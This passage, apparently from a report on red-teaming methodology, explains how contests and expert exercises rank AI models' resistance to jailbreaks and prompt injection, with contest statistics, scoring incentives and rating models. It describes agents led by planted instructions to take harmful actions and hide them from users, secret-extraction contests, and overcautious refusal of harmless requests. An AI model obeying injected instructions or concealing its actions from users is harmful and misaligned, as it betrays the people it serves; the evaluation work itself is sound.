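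Both contests used automated judges to give entrants quick verdicts. For most goals in the Arena, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. If an agent obeyed the planted instruction but mentioned it in its reply, the attack failed.

Requiring concealment changed the margins between models. About 24% of the attacks that got Claude Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action also passed the second check, compared with 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall attack success rates were 0.5% for Opus and 1.3% for Haiku, which implies that Opus took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and Haiku in about 3%. Attacks on Haiku therefore succeeded about 2.6 times as often as attacks on Opus by the contest's definition, but only about 1.5 times as often if the action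 alone counts. These figures are rough, because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks.

Entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attempt for a verdict. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 were judged to be breaks. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A successful attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure, so a system can look stronger than it is if entrants stop submitting once they have nothing more to win from it.

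In the Challenge, entrants could appeal to human experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart. If an appeal succeeded, the original submission time counted, so nobody lost a prize for speed because of a slow review. Appeals find breaks that the automated judge missed. But entrants don't appeal when they are wrongly credited with a break, so a judge that raises many false alarms on one system will still lower that system's ranking. Reviewers can reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of the accepted breaks from each system.

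### What the prizes reward

The Challenge divided its prize money among several kinds of achievement:

| Prize for | Total | Where it sends attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the most goals across all models | $86,000 | First to weak models, then to all of them |
| Each break, as a share of a common pot | $45,000 | To weak models |
| Being first to break a model on all of a wave's goals | $25,800 | To models that nobody has fully broken |
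| Finding harmless requests that models refuse | $10,000 | To overcautious models |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | To weak models |

Paying attackers per break encourages them to target weak systems, which take less work to break. At $5 per break, the example given in the rules, the average attempt on the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, would have earned about 32 cents, compared with 7 cents on the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

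The Challenge limited this incentive by counting each goal on each model only once per person. An entrant who had broken Llama on all 44 goals had nothing more to gain from attacking it.

A prize for the first break tends to draw attackers to the strong models instead. The Challenge paid $300 to the first person who broke a given model on every goal in a wave. Somebody is likely to claim the bounty on a weak model early, which leaves only the bounties on strong ones. Experts are the most likely to win this prize, so it can produce the same pattern as the example of Alder and Birch.

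The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the most attempts in the Challenge, about 110,000 and 119,000, while the three weakest models received between 57,000 and 76,000. The bounties may have contributed to this gap. The cap of one break per goal would have too, since attackers need more attempts to reach it on a strong model.

Other contests influence where attackers focus by how they score them. In its Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge, Microsoft gave more points for harder levels, which rewards teams for beating strong defences even if they aren't the first to do so. The GSMA, the mobile operators' industry body, used entrants' success rates to break ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. This gives entrants who care about the tie-break a reason to avoid strong systems, where most attempts fail.

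An organiser who mainly wants to rank the systems could give each one an equal pot, split evenly among the breaks of that system. If each library assistant has a pot of $1,000, and entrants break Cedar 100 times and Alder ten times, a break pays $10 on Cedar and $100 on Alder. Weak systems soon stop being the most profitable targets, and no single bounty draws the experts to one system.

### Results of the Agent Red Teaming Challenge

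Nearly 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) ranked the models by the share of attempts that succeeded. The table shows the top seven and the bottom three.

| Rank | Model | Attempts | Breaks | ASR (share of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
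| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92,425 | 2,259 | 2.44% |
| 6 | o3 (added late) | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| 7 | o1 | 80,895 | 2,073 | 2.56% |
| 20 | Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| 21 | Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| 22 | Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

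Entrants broke every model on every goal, so ranking the models by goals broken would have left all 22 tied. The share of attempts that succeeded still distinguishes them because it reflects how much effort a break took. A break took about 68 attempts on the first-place model and about 15 on the last-place one.

OpenAI's o3 joined towards the end, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* says this may have inflated its rate. By then, entrants had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that had worked on other models. Ranking by the raw number of breaks would instead have favoured o3, putting it first because it received so few attempts. Even if all those attempts were independent, the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 2.2% to 2.8%, which covers the rates of every model from fourth to eighth place. Another late arrival, which Gray Swan lists only as Orion, came eighteenth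 with 4.64%.

The mix of attacks may have affected the order too. Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct attacks 5.7%. Both figures must use a different denominator from the ranking, since the overall rate per attempt was about 3.5%, lower than either. But the gap is so wide that a model would look much stronger if entrants mostly used direct attacks against it.

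The contest also could not rank its best attackers by breaks alone. Five people tied at 924, and speed decided their order. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken all 44 goals on 21 of the models. The top ten attackers, about 0.5% of the entrants, together scored 8,955 different breaks, at least 14% of the total.

The published ranking leaves seven of the 22 models anonymous at the request of the companies that made them, which is a serious gap for buyers. Google DeepMind and Amazon both had models in the contest, but none of the 15 named models is theirs, so their models must be among the seven. Google DeepMind also sponsored the contest, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Organisers can avoid such gaps by requiring companies to agree to have their models named as a condition of entry.

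### Results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The 464 entrants in the Arena broke all 13 models. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Entrants broke Opus on 13 of the 37 goals that counted, and Gemini on all of them.

These results are about models more than finished products, because Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. They also turned off reasoning for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It is unclear how much this exception affected the ranking. When the researchers replayed stored attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little or no benefit from reasoning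 in other models.

The 50 most active attackers accounted for about 88% of the attempts, submissions and breaks. One entrant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The ranking therefore depends heavily on where a few dozen people spent their time.

Dziemian and colleagues think the ranking reflects the models rather than uneven attention from attackers. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates of successful attacks. This evidence addresses the number of attackers but not their skill, since two models with 150 attackers each could have received very different amounts of time from the ten best.

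For every model, the number of breaks grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts. In a summary for Gray Swan, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. The linear growth also helps with ranking, because it means the order of the models did not depend much on when the contest ended.

The lines could keep rising without entrants finding new weaknesses. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one word changed counted again, so an entrant could reuse the same trick. For several models the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective attack and applied it to other goals. A count of distinct goals broken would have had to level off, since there were only 37.

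### Whether the order lasted

Gray Swan held further rounds of the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The newsletter *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports a prize pool of $40,000 for the first-quarter round, the same as in 2025.

Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks from its contests, gives some indication of whether the order carried over. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from July 2026:

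| Model | Developer | Chance of a break within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic's models also came first in both 2025 contests, but the order behind them changed. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was last in the Challenge, yet by July 2026 Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic.

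Google improved even more. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro while 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Entrants had found 344 of those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others did too, so Gemini 3 Pro was more resistant to this set of attacks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3% on Gray Swan's tracker in December 2026, close to Claude Opus 5's score, though the two figures may come from different editions of the benchmark.

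A buyer therefore shouldn't infer a new model's resistance from its developer's place in an earlier round. Resistance can also differ widely between models from the same company. Attackers were more than twice as likely to break GPT-5.6 Luna as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The benchmark may exaggerate Anthropic's lead. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks the researchers kept from the Arena had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, because entrants had found few that did. If Gray Swan built the July benchmark the same way, it contained few attacks of the kind that work on Claude.

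Reflection also describes a newer three-week contest with prizes for indirect prompt injections against "production agent harnesses", the software that runs a model as an agent in a real product. This contest should be more useful to buyers than the 2025 Arena, which removed the filters.

### Contests in which defences compete too

In the contests above, entrants attack systems that companies have already built. A two-sided contest also invites teams to build defences and ranks both sides.

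The 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) held a capture-the-flag contest of this kind. Defending teams wrote instructions and filters to stop a language model from revealing a secret. Attacking teams then scored by extracting other teams' secrets, and defending teams scored by preventing this.

Every defence failed at least once, so the organisers could not rank them by whether they had ever been broken. Organisers can instead count how many teams broke each defence, or how many attempts they needed. They can also make a defence worth less each time another team breaks it. If it starts at 1,000 points and loses a tenth of its remaining value with each break, it is worth 900 after one break and about 590 after five. Attackers then have a reason to work on defences that nobody has broken yet, and the remaining points can serve as each defence's score. But a defence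 that nobody attacks keeps all its points, so every attacking team has to try every defence.

Two-sided contests also need a test of usefulness. Otherwise, the winning defence could be an assistant that refuses to answer anything.

In Amazon's Nova tournament, university teams built programs to attack coding assistants that other university teams had made safer. RedTWIZ, one of the attacking teams, used a planner that tailored its mix of attacks to each defender's weaknesses. This resembles what a determined adversary would do, but it means two defenders with the same attack success rate (ASR) may have faced very different attacks.

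The ranking of defences also depends on which attackers enter. Suppose one team breaks Alder in 10% of conversations and Birch in 30%, while a second team gets the opposite results. With only these two teams, Alder and Birch tie at an average of 20%. If a third team enters with the same methods as the first, Alder's average drops to about 17% and Birch's rises to about 23%, although neither assistant has changed. Organisers should therefore publish the results for each pair of attacker and defender, so that readers can see whether one defence did better against nearly everyone or only against a particular style of attack.

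Most contests give a blocked attack no points, even if it nearly worked. Strong defences therefore produce long lists of zeros, from which organisers learn little about either the attackers or the defences. ACEA, a two-sided method from September 2026, scores an attack's strength even when the defence blocks it. Organisers can then distinguish a defence that stopped 100 strong attacks from one that stopped 100 weak ones.

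It is difficult to judge the strength of a blocked attack, because an elaborate attack may only look strong. Organisers can check the judges' scores by trying the blocked attacks on other systems. If high-scoring attacks don't succeed there more often than low-scoring ones, the scores shouldn't affect the ranking.

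## Comparing systems when the red team has no fixed rulebook

Contest entrants choose their methods, but the organisers set the goals, the judge and the closing date. An open-ended red team decides all of these itself, often during the work, which makes its findings very hard to turn into a ranking.

### What a count of breaks leaves out

Suppose a tester sends Alder 100 messages and gets it to reveal one novel's ending. If she stops there, she reports a break rate of 1%. If she tries the same trick on the other 39 novels and it works every time, she reports 40 breaks in 139 attempts, or 29%. Alder is equally weak in both cases. The rates differ because her messages are not a sample from any defined set of attacks. Her percentage mostly reflects which messages she chose to send, whereas FAR.AI's random draws from a catalogue estimate what share of its attacks work against a model.

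Testers also spend more time where they expect results. If they give up on Alder after a morning and spend the rest of the week on Birch, Birch will have more breaks partly because it faced longer attacks from more practised testers.

The red team's idea of what counts as a break can also shift during testing. On Monday they may record a broad hint about the murderer as a break. By Friday, after seeing assistants reveal a dozen endings in full, they may no longer record hints, which makes the assistant they tested first look worse than it should.

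Finally, people may disagree about what was in scope. Suppose a tester finds an ending on an error page of the test website. Alder's developer will say that the website failed, not Alder. Whether the finding counts depends on whether the library will use the same website. Similar disputes arise over filters that a developer adds later, and over the judge. In one scenario from OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Anthropic's models, Claude models matched OpenAI's o3 only after the testers allowed for the automated grader's errors.

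Before the release of GPT-5, two outside teams spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connections to other services with prompt injections. They reported 47 findings, of which OpenAI counts ten as notable. The findings help OpenAI make repairs, but neither number shows whether GPT-5 is more or less resistant than a rival that didn't face the same attacks.

### How instructions change the findings

Even a red team with no fixed rulebook gets some instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much these matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways the instructions or conditions differed. Human attackers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts. Some organisers never defined harm, while others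 listed categories with criteria for each. Organisers often told human attackers what not to do, but commonly told AI attackers to ignore ethical limits.

The researchers then ran simulations based on five real sets of instructions for human red teams:

| Source | Intended attackers | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Crowdworkers | 138 | No | Yes |
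| KAIST, a Korean university | People who had experienced stereotyping | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | Cybersecurity professionals | 159 | No | No |
| UK AISI | Contest entrants | 373 | Yes | Yes |

A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added a request about a particular poison. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and a standard program refined them. The researchers tried each attack on five open-weight models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave usable results. The attacker, the refining program and the judge stayed the same throughout.

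| Feature of the instructions | ASR (share of attempts) |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly, more narrowly, with a specific request | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without examples, with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm, with definitions | 18.7%, 15.1% |

Feffer and colleagues compared these effects with differences between the target models, using a statistical model of the odds of a break. A typical difference between target models multiplied the odds by 1.31, and a typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied them by 1.24. These would raise an ASR of 17% to about 21% and 20% respectively. The kind of harm that organisers ask about can therefore matter nearly as much as the model they test. But all the factors analysed explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes, so most of the variation came from differences between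 individual attacks and from chance.

The effects of examples and definitions are the least certain, because each text either had them or didn't. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average for texts with examples and 15.1% for texts with definitions. The UK AISI text had both, so the gap comes from Anthropic's text, which had only examples, and Meta's, which had only definitions. If each text produced a similar number of usable results, attacks based on Anthropic's text must have succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. But Meta also told its workers to avoid clearly offensive words and keep messages to 30 words, and those rules may have lowered the rate more than the definitions did.

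The results for physical harm suggest that instructions can change a ranking because they affect some systems more than others. GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, had an ASR of 13.9% with the broadest instructions and 5.1% when the instructions named loss of life. The pooled figures imply that the other four models averaged about 15% in both cases, so GLM-5.2 looks far more resistant than they do only when the instructions name loss of life. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers a heavily guarded model's refusals, while vaguer attacks get through.

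However, making the instructions more specific also changed their topic. For harm to autonomy, the narrower versions were about copyright. Each kind of harm had only one sequence of increasingly specific instructions, so the simulations can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of topic.

The patterns also appeared when a proprietary frontier model was the attacker or the target. All the attackers were AI models, though, and human attackers may follow instructions more loosely. The results are still good evidence that organisers should publish their instructions with any ranking, or at least describe them if the wording is dangerous.

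### Whether rules spoil the test

Some people object to rulebooks because real attackers don't follow one. If the librarians tell testers to use only the chat window, nobody will try hiding instructions in a publisher's catalogue. Developers who know the rules can also prepare for just the attacks the rules allow. Ganguli and colleagues' study supports this objection, since its crowdworkers missed a class of attacks that staff found by probing informally.

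The opposing view is that without rules, a red team only collects examples of failure. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, argues that a dramatic failure is just an anecdote if nobody recorded which version failed and with which settings. A test that finds nothing is even more dangerous, because people may take it as proof of safety. CSET says that current red teaming of language models doesn't quantify the models' risks.

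Developers' own reports can be hard to compare. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's report on GPT-5. Anthropic gave success rates for automated campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. Both measures are legitimate, but a buyer can't use them to decide which model is more resistant.

The objection to fixed rules is strongest when a red team aims to discover new failures. The case for rules is stronger in a ranking, because the systems must be tested under comparable conditions. As a compromise, the essay proposes that organisers fix the purpose, the system, the testers' authority, the safety limits and the standard of evidence, but let testers choose their methods. A ranking also needs a fixed budget, which is less unrealistic than it may seem because real attackers also run out of time and money.

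A NIST pilot came close to this. The essay reports that 51 red teamers took part between December 2024 and January 2025. They received goals, definitions and examples of forbidden information, and randomly assigned scenarios. NIST said the exercise was not meant to imitate real use. A break in such a test proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

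Any limit on scope can still favour a system whose main weakness lies outside it. Organisers can reduce this problem by adding a day of testing without scope limits and reporting its findings separately from the ranking. They can also keep the exact goals from developers until the test is over, which makes the test harder to prepare for.

The rules may also influence the attackers. The compromise requires a definition of success, but ASR was lower in the simulations when success was defined. If the same is true of human attackers, it may help to give them only a short statement of each goal and leave the detailed criteria to the judges. A small trial comparing short statements with detailed criteria would show whether this makes a difference.

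### A procedure that leaves methods free

For the library, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Write the rules of engagement.** NIST used this term in a 2008 guide for the constraints and permissions that security testers receive before they start. The librarians record each assistant's version, settings, filters and tools. They also state whether a failure of the website counts, what is off limits and who can halt the test.
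2. **Fix the criteria.** They list the goals and decide borderline cases in advance, such as a broad hint about the murderer. Testers report any other failure they find, but it doesn't affect the ranking.
3. **Hide the assistants' names.** All of them appear in the same chat window. At the end, testers guess which was which, so that the librarians can see whether the disguise worked.
4. **Give every assistant equal hours.** The same people attack each one, in a balanced order, and don't share discoveries until everyone has finished. They may not move unused hours to another assistant. If someone finds real personal data and has to stop, the clock stops too.
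5. **Log everything.** The log includes failed attempts and the messages that led up to each break. A screenshot of one reply may hide ten earlier tries.
6. **Judge the logs afterwards.** Judges who don't know which assistant they are reading see the conversations in random order. If their standards drift, the drift affects all the assistants about equally.
7. **Replay the findings.** Testers try every confirmed break on all the assistants, several times each. The results stay separate from the campaign scores, because an attack tends to work best on the system where someone found it.

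The librarians might also test each assistant without its filters and leave those results out of the ranking. CSET suggests this comparison when the aim is to test a model's safeguards. If Birch breaks ten times as often without its filter, its place in the ranking depends on that filter staying on.

Developers already use past findings to compare their own models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from human red teams. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. These comparisons are useful for checking whether old weaknesses remain, but less useful for judging resistance to new attacks.

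### Twelve testers and four assistants

Step 4 calls for what statisticians call a *crossed design*, in which every tester attacks every system. Suppose the library adds a fourth assistant, Dogwood, and hires twelve testers. Each spends two hours on each assistant and tries to reach as many of the 40 goals as possible. That makes 48 campaigns, in this order:

| Testers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
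|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Alder | Birch | Dogwood | Cedar |
| 4–6 | Birch | Cedar | Alder | Dogwood |
| 7–9 | Cedar | Dogwood | Birch | Alder |
| 10–12 | Dogwood | Alder | Cedar | Birch |

Each assistant comes first, second, third and fourth for three testers. It also directly follows each of the other assistants for three testers.

Suppose practice adds one goal per campaign, so testers reach three more goals in their fourth campaign than they would have in their first. The table below compares this design with a test in which everyone attacks the assistants in alphabetical order. The figures are invented averages, and a lower number means more resistance.

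| Assistant | Goals reached without practice | Alphabetical order | Balanced order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Birch | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Cedar | 12 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Dogwood | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

Dogwood is the most resistant assistant, but it drops to second place when everyone attacks the assistants in alphabetical order, because they have had the most practice by the time they reach it. When the order is balanced, practice adds 1.5 goals to every assistant's average, so the ranking doesn't change.

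Differences in skill cancel out in the same way. A tester who reaches three more goals than average on every assistant raises all four averages by the same amount.

The librarians can estimate the three effects separately:

- **System:** they compare the averages of the twelve campaigns against each assistant.
- **Person:** they compare each tester's average over four campaigns with the overall average of 9.25. Someone who averages 12.25 is three goals better than the typical tester.
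- **Order:** they compare the twelve first campaigns, which average 7.75 goals, with the twelve last, which average 10.75. The difference of three goals is the effect of practice.

These estimates use 18 of the 48 pieces of information: one for the overall average, three for differences between assistants, 11 for differences between testers and three for order. The remaining 30 are used to estimate how much results vary for other reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of three goals, the margin of error for the difference between two assistants is about 2.5 goals.

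Cedar is then clearly last, and Dogwood is ahead of Birch. Alder is too close to both Dogwood and Birch to place with confidence. Alder and Dogwood are one goal apart, and separating them would take about 70 testers.

The 48 campaigns can't separate luck from how well a tester's style suits a particular system. If tester 5 does unusually well against Birch, either explanation may be right, and she attacked Birch only once, which isn't enough to tell. A second campaign would help, but by then she would know Birch's weaknesses.

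Testers might also learn something specific from Cedar that works on Alder but not on Birch. This is hard to isolate, because only three testers attack Alder directly after Cedar. The librarians can check whether the three untrained campaigns against each assistant give a similar order, but with so few campaigns they would notice only a large discrepancy.

The calculation also assumes that skill and practice add about the same number of goals on every assistant. That assumption fails if one assistant hardly ever breaks, since experts and beginners will both score near zero on it. Testing every assistant for the same number of hours favours slow ones, because they receive fewer messages in that time, though the logs at least record how many each one received.

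Finally, all twelve testers follow the same instructions, so the results don't show whether other instructions would change the ranking. With 24 testers, the librarians could give each half different instructions and compare the two rankings.

### Experts comparing anonymised models side by side

OpenAI has used a simpler blind design to compare its own models. Red teamers type a message, and two or more anonymised models answer it in parallel. They choose their own methods and judge which reply is safer. Every model is tested by the same person at the same time, so neither differences in red teamers' skill nor the order of testing can favour one model.

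| Comparison | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o | The red teamers | o1 safer in 59.75% of conversations, GPT-4o in 28.48%, ties in 11.76% |
| o3-mini and GPT-4o | The red teamers | o3-mini safer, 73.3% ± 4.0 |
| o3-mini and GPT-4o | Other red teamers | o3-mini safer, 83.1% ± 1.4 |
| o3-mini and GPT-4o | A data-labelling company | o3-mini safer, 82.4% ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) and o3 | The red teamers | GPT-5 safer, 65.1% (63.7% to 66.5%) |

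For the comparison with o3, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security. The recruits tried to get help planning violent attacks and rated the replies throughout each conversation. OpenAI then adjusted the ratings so that long conversations and people who gave many ratings didn't dominate. An interval as narrow as the one in the table would normally require about 4,500 independent ratings. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty may well be larger.

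The o3-mini exercise shows how much the choice of rater can matter. OpenAI (2025) had each conversation rated by the red teamer who wrote it, by other red teamers and by an outside company. All three groups preferred o3-mini to GPT-4o and rated it about level with o1, but the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o was about ten points smaller when red teamers rated their own conversations.

These percentages don't measure how often attacks succeeded, because for o1 and o3-mini OpenAI counted only conversations in which a rater saw at least one unsafe reply. The same percentages could come from an exercise in which nearly every conversation produced an unsafe reply or one in which hardly any did. Raters also considered more than resistance. OpenAI (2024) found that they sometimes preferred GPT-4o's refusals to o1's because GPT-4o's were less terse and offered more explanation, whereas a count of successful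 attacks would have scored two refusals as a tie.

Blinding may also be incomplete. OpenAI notes that o1 gives much more detailed replies than GPT-4o, so an experienced rater may have been able to tell them apart. When both models reply in parallel over a long conversation, the tester's next message can't follow up on both replies equally well, so one model may face a better-aimed attack.

In the side-by-side test, raters preferred o1 about twice as often as GPT-4o, but the order changed when OpenAI counted successful attacks. It let Gray Swan's contestants attack the same families of models, and in the contest reported with o1, about 6% of submissions for harmful text succeeded against o1 and 3.5% against GPT-4o. OpenAI explains that o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once an attacker got past its refusals.

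In a January 2025 contest, o1 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.9%, lower than GPT-4o's 4.0%. The ASR for o3-mini was 3.6%, close to GPT-4o's, although raters had put it level with o1. This contest had different goals from the earlier one and a different definition of success. The earlier contest counted a harmful text as a break if OpenAI's moderation tool gave it a high enough score. The January contest also required a second classifier to find complete, actionable steps or other harmful content.

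A much larger exercise doesn't necessarily give a more precise comparison. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 with more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations across 18 kinds of harm. OpenAI reports that the team found GPT-5 as safe as o3 or safer in most of the critical categories. The 25 experts who compared the two models side by side tested much less, but they produced a number that another team could try to reproduce.

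## Computing a ranking from the results

When every tester spends the same time on every system, organisers can rank the systems by their average results. In most red-team exercises, though, attackers choose their own targets and some repeat the same attack dozens of times, so whoever computes the ranking has to correct for both.

### How raw rates go wrong

The simplest method sorts the systems by ASR (share of attempts). With these invented figures, as in the contest example of Alder and Birch, it puts the weaker system first because the experts preferred to attack the stronger one:

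| Attackers | Attempts on A | ASR on A | Attempts on B | ASR on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 900 | 10% | 100 | 20% |
| Novices | 100 | 1% | 900 | 2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 3.8% |

B has the lower overall rate, yet experts and novices alike break B twice as often as A.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that it involves no logical contradiction. All the rates are correct, but pooling them ignores the different sizes of the groups.

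With only two groups, the correction is easy. If experts and novices each made half the attempts on both systems, the expected rates would be 5.5% for A and 11% for B. But a contest may have hundreds of attackers who each tried only a few systems. Most cells in a table of attackers and systems are then empty, so organisers need a model that can handle missing data.

### Separating skill from strength

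The usual model gives each attacker a skill and each system a strength:

log-odds of a break = attacker skill − system strength

The odds of a break are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An ASR of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so the model can add skill and subtract strength without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

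For the example, the four rates become:

| Attackers | Log-odds on A | Log-odds on B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0.81 |
| Novices | −4.60 | −3.89 | 0.70 |

Subtracting along each row cancels the attackers' skill and leaves the difference in strength. A leads by 0.81 units in the experts' results and by 0.70 in the novices'. The model has a single value for the lead, and a value of about 0.80 makes all the results most likely. This is close to the experts' figure because the novices broke A only once. With that lead, and with experts about 2.5 units more skilled than novices, the model reproduces all four rates to within 0.2 percentage points.

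This works only because both groups attacked both systems. If experts had attacked only A and novices only B, nobody could tell whether A was weak or its attackers were skilled. If some attackers tried A and B while others tried B and C, the model can compare A with C indirectly, through B. But if no chain of shared attackers connects two systems, the results give no basis for ranking one above the other.

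If nobody breaks a system, its best-fitting strength is infinite. Organisers can add a small penalty for extreme values, but the rating then depends partly on the penalty. It is more honest to report that the system is stronger than the attackers could measure.

The model assumes that attackers don't improve during the test and that extra skill helps equally against every system. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues provide some evidence on the second assumption in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They removed the safety training from 22 language models and had them attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. For most targets, the log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line with the attacker's lead in general capability, as measured by a standard exam. This supports subtracting strength from skill on the log-odds scale. But they fitted a separate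 line for each target, so the results don't show that extra skill helps equally against every target.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning. Because general capability is an unreliable guide to resistance, a ranking has to estimate resistance from the attack results.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

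This model adapts the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each attempt counts as a match between an attacker and a system. Elo ratings, which the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960, use the same curve in different units. One log-odds unit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so A's lead of 0.80 is about 140 points.

A's 140-point lead over B means that any attacker's odds of breaking B are about 2.2 times the odds of breaking A. In chess, the same lead would mean a 69% chance of winning, but A and B never play each other. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. A 1,600 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a 1,600 on another unless the two share some systems. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents at games, keeps its scale steady between editions by fixing the average rating of older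 models that haven't changed. It also gives every game the same total weight, however often the agents played it. Contest organisers could weight attack goals in the same way, so that one popular goal doesn't dominate the ranking.

The original Elo method updates the ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + *k* × (result − expected result)

Suppose an attacker rated 1300 faces a system rated 1500, and *k* is 16. The attacker's expected result is 0.24. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains about 12 points and the system loses the same number. If it fails, the attacker loses about 4 points and the system gains them.

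This method gives more weight to recent matches, which suits chess players who improve. A frozen system doesn't improve, so the order of the matches only adds noise. The Bradley–Terry method avoids this by fitting all the results at once.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared several rating methods on votes about which of two chatbots answered better. One dataset had about 245,000 votes on 57 models, some of which appeared far more often than others. Where one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo. Elo predicted new results better, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.90 against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry.

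The second dataset had 2,858 votes spread evenly over 11 models. The methods predicted new results about equally well, and each produced nearly the same ranking as the plain win rate, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. A rating model therefore adds little to a balanced test like the library's, with twelve testers and four assistants, and is more useful when attackers choose their targets.

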